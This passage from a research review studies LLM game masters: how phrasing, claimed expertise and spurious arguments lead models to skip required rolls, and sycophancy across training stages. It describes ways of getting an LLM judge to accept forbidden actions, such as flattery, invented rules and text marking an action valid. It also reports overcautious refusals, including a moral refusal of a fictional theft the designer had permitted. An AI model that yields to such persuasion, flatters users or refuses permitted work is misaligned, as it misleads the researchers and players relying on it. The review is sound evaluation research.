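The effect of phrasing is the firmest result, because the four versions share a scene and a correct answer. Compared with the neutral version, a spurious reason raised the failure rate by about 13 percentage points, a claim of expertise by 6, and a bare claim of success by 3. The thief who writes "and slip away unseen" is making a bare claim of success, and would probably fare better by explaining that the noise of the market would cover the snip of the cord. Chen and colleagues suspect that models trained to please users treat a player's claims as creative writing that they should accommodate.

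Spurious reasoning worked best against 17 of the 22 models, but against Claude Haiku 4.5, claimed expertise worked more often (18.92%) than spurious reasoning (11.28%). So how much an agent gains from its writing style depends on which model is the game master.

The choice of world mattered much less. Average false-pass rates were 10.4% in scenes set in ancient China and between 8.4% and 9.4% in modern cities, 1920s cities and wilderness.

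### Newer models and reasoning models

Overall failure rates, which combine false passes and false checks, ranged from 2.47% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 18.17% for GPT-5.4. The table shows seven of the models. Its two middle columns cover only the items that require a roll.

| Model | Neutral | Spurious reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.69% | 3.04% | 2.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.87% | 9.42% | 3.11% |
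| GPT-5.5 | 2.69% | 19.53% | 7.18% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.09% | 21.70% | 8.58% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5.56% | 19.53% | 10.88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.41% | 23.61% | 16.48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.33% | 43.14% | 18.17% |

Newer models were not reliably stricter. GPT-5 failed 14.34% of the time, GPT-5.4 failed more often, and the smaller GPT-5-mini failed 5.25% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the latest models from each company, failed less often than their immediate predecessors. A researcher who upgrades the game master halfway through a study may therefore raise or lower the success rate.

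Chen and colleagues class two of the 22 models as reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest failure rate of the DeepSeek models, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking failed more often than Qwen3-235B-Instruct. In the Qwen pair, which is the closest comparison, switching from neutral phrasing to spurious reasoning raised the failure rate less for the Thinking version (14 points) than for the Instruct version (22 points). The Thinking version did worse overall mainly because it skipped more rolls when the player used neutral phrasing or left out the risk.

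Two models are too few to settle the question, and the classification of GPT-5 as a standard model is doubtful. It averaged 16.5 seconds per ruling, compared with 14.0 for DeepSeek-R1, so it may well have reasoned at length too.

### Does a skipped roll mean success?

Chen and colleagues conclude that models are systematically lenient. The gap between 9.26% and 0.08% seems to support this, but the score depends only on whether the model called for a roll. Under the instructions, an action needed no roll if it was bound to succeed or bound to fail. A model that answered "no roll" because it thought the attempt was hopeless would have been scored as a false pass, even though the player's attempt would have failed.

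This could happen in another of their scenes, where a character wants to jump a wide gap between rain-soaked roofs. In the version with spurious reasoning, the player claims that surface tension and a 45-degree foot angle will carry them twice as far. A strict game master might decide that no one can jump like that and rule the leap an automatic failure. Spurious reasoning is probably the phrasing most likely to provoke such rulings, so some of its 13-point effect may come from strictness. Someone could settle this by using the models' short written reasons to sort the false passes into granted successes and automatic failures.

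The ambiguity makes a large difference to the success rate. Suppose that the dice would let 30% of thefts succeed, as in the farmers' strict village, and that the game master skips the roll in a share *f* of cases. If every skipped roll is a success, the success rate is

$$s = f + 0.3(1-f)$$

If every skipped roll is a failure, the success rate is only 0.3(1 − *f*), where *f* is the false-pass rate. For spurious reasoning, *f* averages 17.05%, so the success rate could be from 25% to 42%. The upper figure is just above the 40% at which the farmers do better to respond to theft by stealing, and the lower one is below the 30% chance the dice give. For GPT-5.4 under the same phrasing, the range is 17% to 60%.

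Even on the most lenient reading, the models are far from the game master who lets 95% of thefts succeed. To match that rate, a model would have to skip the roll and grant success in about 93% of cases. But the test gave each model a single task and included the relevant principle in its instructions. A game master that also has to narrate, track several characters and advance a story may be more lenient, but CoC-Seduce does not measure this.

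### How hard the cases were

The controls were also much easier than the items that need a roll. Chen and colleagues told the generating models to write control scenes with no obstacle, adversary or hazard, in which any ordinary person would act without hesitation. The controls cover only physical and investigative skills, whereas the items that need a roll also cover combat and professional skills. The near absence of false checks shows that models rarely demand dice when nothing can go wrong, but not what they do in borderline cases, such as a trained climber tackling a low, dry wall. If models often demanded needless rolls in those cases, the imbalance between the two kinds of error would shrink.

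Difficulty also varied with the model that wrote the scene. The 22 models failed 17.00% of the time on material from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2.11% on material from GPT-5.4. Each generating model wrote both the scenes and the players' arguments, so Gemini's players may have been more persuasive. But even with neutral phrasing, the false-pass rate was 6.71% on Gemini's scenes and 0.34% on GPT-5.4's. Gemini's scenes were evidently harder to judge, or had more debatable answers, even without persuasive arguments.

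The average of 9.26% therefore depends on an equal mix of three writers. If GPT-5.4 had been the only writer, the same 22 models would have seemed almost unaffected by pressure. Comparisons between phrasings are more reliable because they hold the scene constant, and comparisons between models are more reliable because all the models ruled on nearly the same items.

Chen and colleagues tested whether models were more vulnerable to material from their own family and found no clear effect. After they adjusted for the overall strength of each writer and each family, the ratio of actual to expected failures was 1.11 for GPT, 0.88 for Claude and 1.11 for Gemini.

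For a simulated society, the most useful results would be those on theft. Sleight of hand and stealth are among the 16 skills tested, and each has 288 items that require a roll. Chen and colleagues report failure rates by phrasing and setting but not by skill, so the rate for picking pockets is unknown, though someone could calculate it from their data. They left out social skills, so their results apply to a farmer who breaks into his neighbour's barn but not to one who persuades the neighbour to leave it open.

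### Actions that should simply fail

Tests with forbidden or impossible actions avoid the ambiguity of the skipped roll, because a model that allows such an action has certainly been too permissive. Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026), in *CriticaLLM*, built a game master for a simplified version of Dungeons & Dragons in which a separate judge model accepts or rejects each action before the story continues. They tried eleven techniques to get the judge to accept forbidden actions, such as opening a chest from two squares away. The techniques included begging, flattery, jokes, citing an invented rulebook passage and inserting a line of text that marked the action as valid.

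Berlaimont and colleagues tested each technique with ten prompts and submitted each prompt 20 times, because the answers vary randomly. The judge usually refused, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, gave in much more often than the smaller Gemma 2, with 9 billion. None of the eleven techniques was a plain request, so it is hard to tell how much difference the persuasion made. All four models tested were also well over a year old when the paper appeared.

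The judge also refused legitimate actions. It stopped a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost on the grounds that ghosts aren't physical, and it stopped a female character from exploring alone but allowed a male character to do so. Even so, six of nine experienced players who tried the game found the checks easy or fairly easy to get round.

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, some newer than any in CoC-Seduce, as simulators of software, games and other environments. It ran each action in a real program and compared the model's prediction with the result. In the 155 cases where the program blocked the action or returned an error, the models predicted success in 6.58% of their answers. When the action succeeded, they predicted an error in 1.21% of their answers.

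This is better evidence of a lean towards permission than the gap in CoC-Seduce, because the comparison group is 1,477 varied actions rather than a few trivial ones, and because nobody was trying to persuade the model. The comparison is still rough. The blocked actions came mostly from short, simple tests, and 89 of the 155 followed one template, in which the action referred to something that didn't exist. For some of the successful actions, it was unclear whether the model's answer predicted success or an error.

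In one failure, Qwen 3.8 Max did not enforce a crafting limit set eleven turns earlier. The player had already used up the quota and tried to make another item. The model predicted that the item was made, which would be a sensible answer if the action were considered alone.

Models generally did worse when the deciding event was further back. They succeeded 42.3% of the time when it was within 40 turns and 11.4% when it was further back than that, though cases with long histories also tended to require longer and more complicated answers.

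Saban and colleagues also included 92 items in which the simulated environment should correct or refuse a false assertion. The models gave fully correct answers 8.26% of the time, and the best, Qwen 3.8 Max, did so on 20 of the 92 items. The failure rate overstates how readily models accept falsehoods, because an answer failed if any value in it was wrong, even if the model had rejected the false claim.

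### When the facts are in front of the model

A model's memory can make it more permissive. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a simulated household in which an agent tried to take a soap bottle out of a rubbish bin. The model predicted that the agent would get the bottle, but nothing happened in the actual environment. The paper traces the error to retrieved memories of similar actions, including one in which the agent had picked up another bottle from a shelf. This is a single case, but game masters in Concordia also retrieve earlier events, so a record of successful thefts might make the next theft look easier than it is.

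Models did much better when researchers gave them the relevant facts and the rule. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed seven models the complete current state of an environment and the code that governed the action. In all 20 cases where the action should fail, every model left the state unchanged.

Some of that success may have come from a habit of reporting no change, since many of the models also reported no change when an action should have altered five or more values. But six of the seven reproduced the exact error message in 80% to 95% of the cases where the action failed, so they usually recognised the failure. The seventh, Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost marks mostly for leaving out the required formatting. There were only twenty cases, and no player argued with the ruling, but the result suggests that a game master is less likely to let a farmer spend money he doesn't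 have if the prompt includes both his balance and the rule about payment.

Even when rulings are reliable, narration can contain errors that make the world harsher. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, built a text adventure in which a program decided every outcome and Claude Haiku 4.5 only described it. The player had a limited number of actions, and the narrator's descriptions contradicted the number remaining in 407 of 5,181 cases. About 95% of these errors understated how many were left. The errors were concentrated in games where the narrator described the remaining actions as the brightness of a lantern, and almost disappeared when it gave a plain number.

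## What game transcripts and players report

In a full game, each ruling builds on dozens of earlier ones, and players can help each other, argue or try again. A test of single rulings, like the one by Chen and colleagues, leaves this out. Studies of complete games include it, but few of them count how often the game master allowed something it should have stopped. The most detailed of them is from 2024.

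### GPT-4 in the Labyrinth

*You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses a tabletop game based on the film *Labyrinth*. The players have 13 hours to cross a maze and defeat the Goblin King. When a character tries something that could fail, the game master sets a difficulty and the player rolls a six-sided die. The character succeeds if the roll is at least as high as the difficulty.

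Song and colleagues ran 24 scenes from the game book under each of six settings, producing 144 transcripts. GPT-4, which newer models overtook long ago, played both the game master and the four adventurers. In some settings the game master could call functions, small programs that each do one fixed job. One rolled the die, and the others changed the state, the record of what the characters own and what is around them.

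Seven people then rated the game master's replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for reliability, which covered keeping to the rules, guiding the players and turning down invalid actions. The last column gives the p-value for the comparison with the top row, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two settings were equally reliable.

| What the game master had | Reliability | p-value |
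|---|---|---|
| Dice function and state functions | 3.94 | |
| No functions and no tracked state | 3.79 | 0.74 |
| A state that GPT-4 rewrote itself, no functions | 3.67 | 0.18 |
| Dice function only, with a state that never changed | 3.56 | 0.27 |
| A state that never changed, no functions | 3.47 | 0.03 |
| State functions only | 3.31 | 0.009 |

Reliability is the study's closest measure of leniency. The scale ran from 1, for a game master that blatantly ignored the rules or was completely generous with invalid moves, to 5, for one that kept to the rules and corrected such moves. But the score also depended on how well the game master knew the rules and moved the story along, so readers cannot tell from the average of 3.56 how many invalid moves succeeded.

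The game master with all the functions scored highest, but its leads over the dice-only version and the one with no functions or tracked state could easily be due to chance. Each rater read only two scenes, played under all six settings, so the ratings cover at most 14 of the 24 scenes.

Song and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the game master without functions or tracked state quoted the rules and corrected players more often than the other game masters did. They attributed this to its shorter prompt, which contained the rules but no long descriptions of functions and objects.

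Its corrections were not always right. In one scene, Sir Lukas offers a friend his enchanted quill to distract an opponent, and the game master wrongly replies that he has no such quill. The rater still gave the reply a 5 for reliability, so a game master can earn a high score by sounding strict. In another scene, the game master rightly tells one player that it is someone else's turn to roll, and tells another not to speak for a dwarf whom the game master controls, but it overlooks a third player who has just set the difficulty of the test himself.

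### A fair die and a foolish plan

One of the dice-only transcripts shows how a ruling can be generous even when the die is fair. A troll called Noby is using a golden key as a toothpick. Kyle, one of the adventurers, tries to persuade him to hand it over by warning him about putting sharp objects in his mouth. Jake, another player, pretends to be the game master and announces that the difficulty is 5.

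Two more players offer to help. Sir Lukas will use his honourable character to win the troll's respect, and Carl will listen to how Noby picks his teeth, in case it gives them a clue. The real game master lowers the difficulty to 3 and rolls a 5, and Noby gives up the key.

The rater gave this reply the lowest possible score. He thought Carl's help was ridiculous, and the game master had rolled without questioning it. The game master had also let Jake set the difficulty without comment.

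With one die, the chance of success is 33% at difficulty 5 and 67% at difficulty 3, so the offers of help doubled Kyle's chances. If each offer lowered the difficulty by one, listening to a troll pick his teeth raised the chance from 50% to 67%. The roll was a 5, which would have succeeded at the original difficulty too, so the outcome alone would not have revealed a problem.

The program rolled the die and compared the numbers correctly, but the language model had supplied the difficulty. The function checked that the player existed and whether his traits helped or hindered him. It did not check whether his friends' plan made sense, so in the market town, a thief's accomplice could improve the odds of a theft by humming a tune. A dice roll cannot correct this, because it only applies the odds that the game master has chosen.

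One rater commented that the dice-only game master often allowed unrealistic moves too easily. That comment and the troll scene are good evidence that the problem occurs, but Song and colleagues did not count how often it does.

Without a dice function, the game master would ask the players to roll, the players would announce that they were rolling, and then everyone would wait for a result that never came. These stalled attempts neither succeed nor fail, and leaving them out would distort the success rate.

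The game master could make a sound ruling and still fail to update the game state correctly. In 30 separate tests of these updates, the version with all the functions was right 42% of the time, the version with only state functions 46%, and GPT-4 rewriting the state itself 27%. In one case, the game master with all the functions rolled for each player's action but never recorded a canister of sleeping gas that had just landed beside them.

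### Players who steered the story

In *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*, Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025) had 12 people play two versions of the game ChatRPG. The older version sent the whole conversation to a GPT-4 model with a single set of instructions. In the newer version, one agent narrated and could use tools to work out battles, injuries and healing, while a second agent recorded places and characters.

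Many players called the older version overly permissive. One player noticed that the characters in the newer version were "not just going to accept anything". Another felt that the game master guided them in the newer version, but that they guided the game master in the older one.

The older version could also be harsh for no reason. When one player tried to kick a ball, the game master made the character trip. In fights, characters stumbled or injured themselves unless the player described the attack in detail. A player might persuade a character to do almost anything and still fail at something easy. An average success rate could hide both problems, because the undeserved failures would offset some of the undeserved successes.

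On the questionnaires, the newer version scored higher for the coherence of its story (2.25 against 1.00) and for the players' sense of mastery (2.33 against 0.68). It also scored slightly higher for autonomy, the feeling of being free to choose, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was therefore no sign that players felt less free when the characters resisted them more. But the two versions differed in many other ways, and Jørgensen and colleagues did not count how many invalid actions either allowed.

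The prompts may have encouraged some of the generosity. In both versions, the model's action-handling instructions were to describe everything that happens as the player "completes this action", which implies that the player will complete it. The players' complaints are therefore about a model with these particular instructions.

Two of the designers, Jørgensen and Tharmabalan, later wrote in *Narrative Adherence in LLM-driven Games* (2025) that both versions were too compliant, often accepting actions that contradicted or skipped important events in the story. They wanted the game master to follow a written adventure, which is a different standard from plausibility. If the plot requires the hero to fight a wolf, walking round it may spoil the plot even though it is realistic.

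In a third version, they added an agent that checks each action against the story, and they tested several ways of responding to actions that failed the check. The 12 players rated a flat refusal as the least appropriate response and preferred the action to have consequences within the story. A correct refusal can therefore annoy players, which makes their satisfaction a poor measure of whether a ruling was correct.

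### Players who got stuck

All nine people who tried CriticaLLM, the Dungeons & Dragons system with a separate judge model, had at least one action rejected. Six found the rejections fairly legitimate and three did not.

Berlaimont and colleagues present these answers as support for the judge, which they say kept the game within its rules and story. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont are more critical in *Large Language Models as RPG Game Masters* (2025), a master's thesis on the same system and the same nine players. They write that the rejections often felt unwarranted, since most people were playing honestly. Both accounts rest on one survey, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

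The thesis also describes players who could not continue. One had chosen a Star Wars theme, and the game master produced a fight against a spaceship inside a dungeon. The judge then forbade every sword attack because a person cannot damage a spaceship with a sword. Each refusal was physically reasonable, but together they left the player unable to continue.

Most of the players also found the judge at least fairly easy to get round, although it usually kept its original decision in the controlled test. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont report that more persuasive wording changed the decision in that test in 8% of cases for Gemma 2, 11% for GPT-4o-mini, 12% for Mistral Small and 22% for Llama 3.3.

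Players can try again, which may explain the difference. If each attempt has a separate 22% chance of getting past the judge, a player has about a 53% chance of succeeding within three tries and 71% within five. With an 8% chance per attempt, the figures are 22% and 34%. Rewording the action reduces the number of tries needed. Players who "activated the access mechanism to the next room" instead of opening the door were using the most effective technique in the test, which worked 25% to 40% of the time, depending on the model. An agent in a simulated town could also retry and reword its actions, unless the game master has a record of having already refused.

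### Too little danger

A game can also feel easy when its rulings are strict. In *Exploring the Potential of LLM-based Agents as Dungeon Masters*, Sakellaridis (2024) trained a version of ChatGPT on transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons, and had it run a published adventure for seven players. Three of the seven felt their characters were never in enough danger. Three also felt pushed down a particular path, which would be surprising if the game master agreed to everything.

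On a standard questionnaire, the model's games scored 1.73 for challenge, and three comparison sessions run by a human scored 1.6. The difference was not statistically significant. The lack of danger might mean that the model let risky actions succeed, or that it rarely put the characters at risk. Sakellaridis did not measure how the model ruled on invalid actions, but suggests that it handled conflict too cautiously.

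One exchange in the thesis shows how hard it can be to judge leniency from a transcript. A player asks Yusdrayl, who leads a tribe of small reptilian creatures called kobolds, to send her fighters against the neighbouring goblins as a distraction while he rescues the tribe's stolen dragon. She praises his courage and cunning and agrees at once, without a roll. The game master may be giving in to the player, but a human might well have ruled the same way, since Yusdrayl badly wants the dragon back and also threatens to kill the player if he betrays her.

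### Designers' complaints and a refused theft

People who build these games as a hobby report the same tendency. Bicking (2025), in *intra llm text adventure*, describes story-driven games in which the player's real task is to steer the plot until success becomes "a narrative demand", meaning that the story would seem wrong if the hero failed. He made his own game rewrite players' input as attempts, so a declaration that two characters were quarrelling became an attempt to provoke a quarrel.

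A contributor to *OpenClaw and IF*, a discussion on an interactive fiction forum, had also tried to restrict what a model could do. The model was still "an overly favorable GM", the contributor found, and tracked the state of the world poorly, especially once the world grew large.

These reports deserve some weight because designers have watched their game masters over many turns. But neither writer says how many attempts the model should have refused or how many it did refuse. The reports therefore show that permissive game masters are a familiar problem, but not how common they are.

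Another designer had the opposite problem with a Dungeons & Dragons game, described in *Can Ethics Be Adjusted for Gameplay?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from the days of ChatGPT 3.5. A character named Wendy waits until Bryn, the shopkeeper, is busy, then reaches for a dagger to steal it. The game master refuses to let her try, on the grounds that it cannot support stealing or dishonest behaviour, rather than for a practical reason such as a locked case or a watchful owner.

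The designer's instructions had expressly allowed dishonest actions against characters like Bryn if the player passed a test of ability. They included an example in which a player who steals a gemstone from a market stall needs to roll 17 or more on a 20-sided die, a 20% chance before any bonus for skill. When asked, the game master correctly identified Bryn as a character under its own control, so it had not mistaken him for another player.

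Small changes affected the results. Another forum user tried the main instructions in ChatGPT 3.5 and found they worked, though the designer could still get a warning by continuing the same conversation. A third user proposed a different prompt for a "dark, grim" story. In the demonstration, the player punches a stranger in a tavern and takes his drink. After a dice roll of 12, the player keeps the drink and earns the room's respect for a while.

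A moral refusal has different consequences from a failed theft. Wendy does not get the dagger, but Bryn doesn't catch her and she pays no fine. If the farmers' game master refused thefts in this way, the farmers could only trade honestly, and a researcher might mistake them for honest agents even if they had tried to steal every day.

Violent actions can meet the same kind of obstacle. Jørgensen and colleagues report that OpenAI's content filters interrupted some players' fights during the ChatRPG tests, so whether a fictional attack went ahead could depend on how violent it sounded. A game master may be lenient about a far-fetched plan to charm a troll but strict about an easy theft, so a single success rate for all actions would not accurately describe how it rules on either.

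The refused dagger is one anecdote about an old model, and current models may be much more willing to narrate a theft. It is still a reason to measure thefts, trades and acts of persuasion separately.

### Whole games and single rulings

A transcript records the outcome of a character's attempt, so it can show whether a skipped dice roll meant success or failure. The test by Chen and colleagues leaves this open. The transcript of the troll scene also shows who set the difficulty, who lowered it and on what grounds. The game master would have passed a test that checked only whether persuading Noby required a roll.

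Errors also add up over a whole game. In a typical game of CriticaLLM, the judge checked players' input about 90 times. A judge that was wrong once in 50 checks would score very well on a test, but it would make nearly two mistakes per game, and one of those could be enough to leave a player stuck.

A transcript contains only the attempts that players made. If no one tries to steal, it has no rulings on theft. Yu and colleagues' automated player, for example, attempted only what the game master had suggested. Players also choose their words to suit the moment, so a reader cannot tell whether a bold claim succeeded because of its wording or because the action was easy. Chen and colleagues separated these two explanations by testing the same action in several phrasings.

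Readers of a transcript also have no agreed answer to compare a ruling with. They have to decide afterwards whether Yusdrayl should have agreed to the plan, and they may miss a detail as simple as the quill in Sir Lukas's bag. Researchers could combine the two methods to measure how often theft succeeds in a simulated town. Agents would attempt thefts with known odds at set points in a running game, and the researchers would then follow the stolen goods through the rest of the transcript.

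## Why models grant attempts, and when designers want them to

Chen and colleagues suggest that models grant unearned success because developers optimise them to keep a text coherent and to please users. Chen and colleagues did not test either of these two separate causes. A model may also have learned from fiction that heroes usually succeed, or it may lack the facts it needs to refuse an attempt.

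| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training rewards agreement with the user | Leniency grows at the training stages that teach a model to please, and when a player insists |
| The model continues the text consistently | Models trained only to predict text are lenient too, whoever makes the claim |
| The model has learned from fiction | A main character succeeds more often than a passer-by at the same action |
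| The model lacks the relevant facts | Supplying the facts removes the leniency, and the player's wording makes no difference |

### Pleasing the player and continuing the text

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Developers train a model in three stages, which help explain where this tendency comes from. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, which produces a base model. In fine-tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer.

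*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how preference training could make a model too agreeable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form of this training. If people favour answers that accept their premises, a second model trained to predict their preferences will learn to score agreement highly. Developers then train the main model to earn high scores from the second, which further strengthens the tendency to agree.

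Much of the sycophancy seems to arise before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every training stage. After fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

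Part of one test counts how often a model accepts the premise of a user's statement instead of challenging it, a choice close to the one a game master makes. Base models already accepted such premises often, and for most models the rate changed little during later training. Preference training may still have had an indirect effect, because larger models that had been through it wrote many of the fine-tuning examples.

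Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, come closest to separating the first two causes. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". For each question they calculated the model's lead, which measures how strongly it favours its own answer over the suggested one:

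$$\text{lead} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

The push is the amount by which the added sentence reduces the lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

The same arithmetic would apply to a game master. Suppose it gives an 80% probability to calling for a dice roll and 20% to skipping it, a lead of about 1.4. An argument with a push of 1 against rolling lowers the 80% to about 60%, so a roll is still more likely. If the game master had started at 60%, the same argument would lower it to about 36%, and it would usually skip the roll. An argument too weak to change the more likely ruling in a clear case can therefore change it in a borderline one.

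In Yao and colleagues' tests, every base model moved towards a claim in the prompt, and a professor's claim had more effect than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Even a sentence that only mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. This fits the idea that models continue a text in a way that is consistent with what it already says. The word "unseen" in the thief's sentence may make an unseen escape more likely in the event statement, even if nobody has trained the model to please.

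Giving way in conversation had a different origin. When a user answered a correct reply with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answer, and every later version abandoned its answer more often than its base model did. When the user named an alternative instead, the later versions switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence changed only 12% to 52% of their answers when it came before the question.

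The difference matters for a simulated town. In an ordinary Concordia turn, the game master receives the attempt once, as part of a prompt, which is closer to the situation in which base models also gave way. A player who can dispute a ruling may also benefit from the other tendency.

Yang and colleagues found the opposite when users pushed back. All three of their base models abandoned correct answers more often than the finished models did. But the simulated users in this study supported some objections with arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues used an objection with no reason attached. Yang and colleagues also scored free-form replies, which base models often garble.

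Neither group studied rulings, and comparing training stages cannot fully separate the two causes, because people often agree with each other in ordinary text too. Chen and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of the text-continuation account. A bare claim of success is the phrasing a refusal most directly contradicts, yet it caused fewer errors than a claim of expertise or a spurious argument. A better test would give Chen and colleagues' scenes to the base and finished versions of the same model, and move the claim of success from the player to a bystander. If the model has a tendency to please the player, the bystander's claim should have less effect.

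### What models learn from stories

Human authors often make their heroes fail for most of the plot, even though the heroes usually win in the end. A model that simply copied human fiction should therefore keep readers in doubt for about as long.

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Spoiler Alert* that language models give away the endings of their stories sooner than human writers do. They paused each story after every sentence, had a model write 100 possible endings, and counted how many failed to match what actually happened. In the last fifth of each story, the share of wrong guesses was about 61% for *New Yorker* stories, 31% and 38% for two collections of amateur stories, and 22% for stories by ten leading language models.

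A predictable ending can be a sad one, so this does not measure how often heroes succeed. However, *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) reports that characters in models' science fiction have more positive relationships than those in human-written stories. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes generated stories as uniformly positive and low in emotional intensity. Human fiction alone is therefore unlikely to explain why things go so well for characters in models' stories.

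Latitude, the company that runs the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, blames preference training for models' leniency. According to the notes for Latitude's *Wayfarer-Large-70B-Llama-3.3*, players complained that models were too nice and never let them fail or die. To train a harsher model, the company had one language model narrate adventures while another played, until the main character died or the text reached a set length. The main character often failed in these adventures.

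Latitude reports that players loved the result, but it gives no measurements of the model's rulings. The retraining also does not show why the original model was lenient, since examples full of failure could make a model harsher regardless of the cause. In the sample exchange, the player peers into the darkness and a monster immediately eats them. A game master that kills characters for looking around is no more realistic than one that lets every theft succeed. For a later model, *Equinox 31B*, Latitude mixed unforgiving adventures with quiet stories of everyday life.

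The CoC-Seduce results also suggest that storytelling habits do not fully explain why models grant attempts. The models in that test gave only a decision, a skill and a short reason, so they had no story to continue, but they still skipped required rolls. A researcher could test the influence of fiction directly by having the hero and a passer-by attempt the same theft and comparing the rulings.

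### Facts the game master does not have

If the prompt doesn't include a buyer's balance, the game master has no basis for refusing a payment of fifty coins. When Liu and colleagues gave models the full state and the governing code, no model allowed an action that should have failed. Latitude, describing its own product in an April 2026 press release, makes a similar diagnosis. It contrasts the "agreeable improvisation" of most AI systems with its own engine, which tracks health, possessions and money.

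An experiment has clearly separated only one of the four causes, missing facts, from the rest. Chen and colleagues changed only the phrasing, not the facts of each scene, so missing facts cannot explain why models made more errors after a spurious argument than after a plain statement. Missing facts could still explain many errors in long games, where the deciding fact may be dozens of turns back.

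Missing facts alone don't favour the player. A game master that doesn't know whether the barn is locked could just as easily write that it is. Its ruling may depend on the player's wording, the model's training, or a designer's instruction to say yes.

### The case for saying yes

Good game masters often deliberately lean towards saying yes to players. The Alexandrian, a blog about running tabletop games, recommends letting players do what they propose unless there is a specific and interesting reason not to. It calls this rule "Default to Yes".

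The main argument for permissive adjudication is that nobody can prepare a whole world. Suppose a player in a city of half a million people looks for a blacksmith, and the game master's notes don't mention one. A city that size almost certainly has a blacksmith, so the game master should add one. If only things in the notes exist, players have to guess what the game master wrote down, and they lose the chance to contribute ideas. Permissive adjudication also restrains game masters who refuse anything that would take the story off their planned path.

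The blog The Alexandrian rejects the advice to "Always Say Yes", giving the example of a game master who lets Gandalf use his skill with fireworks to build a nuclear bomb. It traces the advice to improvised theatre and argues that it suits tabletop games badly, because improvisers invent the world together, while a game master creates it and the players mainly play characters in it. Even on stage, one character can refuse another, since otherwise no scene could contain a conflict. A game master could likewise accept that the city has a blacksmith without accepting that he works for free.

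Adding the blacksmith is not permissive adjudication, because the situation warrants it. A game master that refused to add him would make the world less realistic.

A strict game master can also prevent cooperation. Suppose the two farmers agree to share a guard dog on alternate nights. If the simulation tracks wheat and coins but has no rule about dogs, a strict game master may reject the deal as unsupported, although real neighbours could easily make it. Suppose the deal is worth 4 sacks to each farmer, an ordinary trade is worth 3, and a refusal means they lose the day's trade. If the game master wrongly refuses such deals with probability *r*, proposing one is worth 4(1 − *r*) sacks on average. This is less than 3 when *r* is above 25%, so sensible farmers would stop proposing anything new, and a researcher might mistake this for a lack of imagination.

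People invent arrangements that researchers haven't planned for. The participants in Kimbrough's experiment traded by taking goods from each other, and a game master that didn't let players take each other's goods would have prevented this trade. The evidence that language models make this mistake is less direct. CriticaLLM's judge wrongly stopped a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost, but the player wasn't trying to make a bargain.

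### Invention in open-ended wargames

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, go further and argue that some games would be impossible if the model couldn't invent things. They use "wargame" for any realistic exercise in decision-making, including one about a natural disaster or a faulty computer system. In some wargames, players choose from a fixed list of moves and the rules determine the consequences. In open-ended ones, players describe in their own words what they would do, and a moderator decides what happens. Most earlier wargames with language models used fixed lists of moves; one allowed 7 types of move and another allowed 27. Hogan and Brennen built a system called Snow Globe for open-ended wargames.

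Snow Globe's game master receives every player's plan, with an instruction to weave the plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens over a given period, such as the next month. Real crises also include events that no leader ordered, such as riots. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" could get the model to supply these.

According to one paper, hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, "is the key to making open-ended LLM wargames work". A game master that could only repeat its prompt couldn't tell the players what happened next.

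Hogan and Brennen tested whether the players' aims affected the outcome in a crisis between two fictional countries that both wanted the same province. Each leader was either a dove, who wanted to avoid war at all costs, or a hawk, who would accept one. In 20 runs of each pairing, armed conflict broke out once between two doves, 4 times between a dove and a hawk, and 14 times between two hawks. They advise against relying on the exact frequencies, but the players' aims clearly mattered. Since they did not try a stricter game master, the experiment cannot show whether leniency helped.

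In an open-ended game, the game master has to invent what follows from the players' choices. This does not justify granting every attempt, because an invented consequence can be a mutiny as easily as a victory. Nor does the game master need to make the players' choices for them, and Hogan and Brennen list invented player plans among their game master's most common faults.

### One ruling, three purposes

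How generous a game master should be depends on what the simulation is for. Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish three purposes, adapted from an essay by the game designer Ron Edwards about what people want from tabletop games. An Evaluationist wants to compare AI systems and needs a fair contest with clear scores. A Dramatist wants a good story. A Simulationist wants to model a real social or physical process, which requires causes to have realistic effects.

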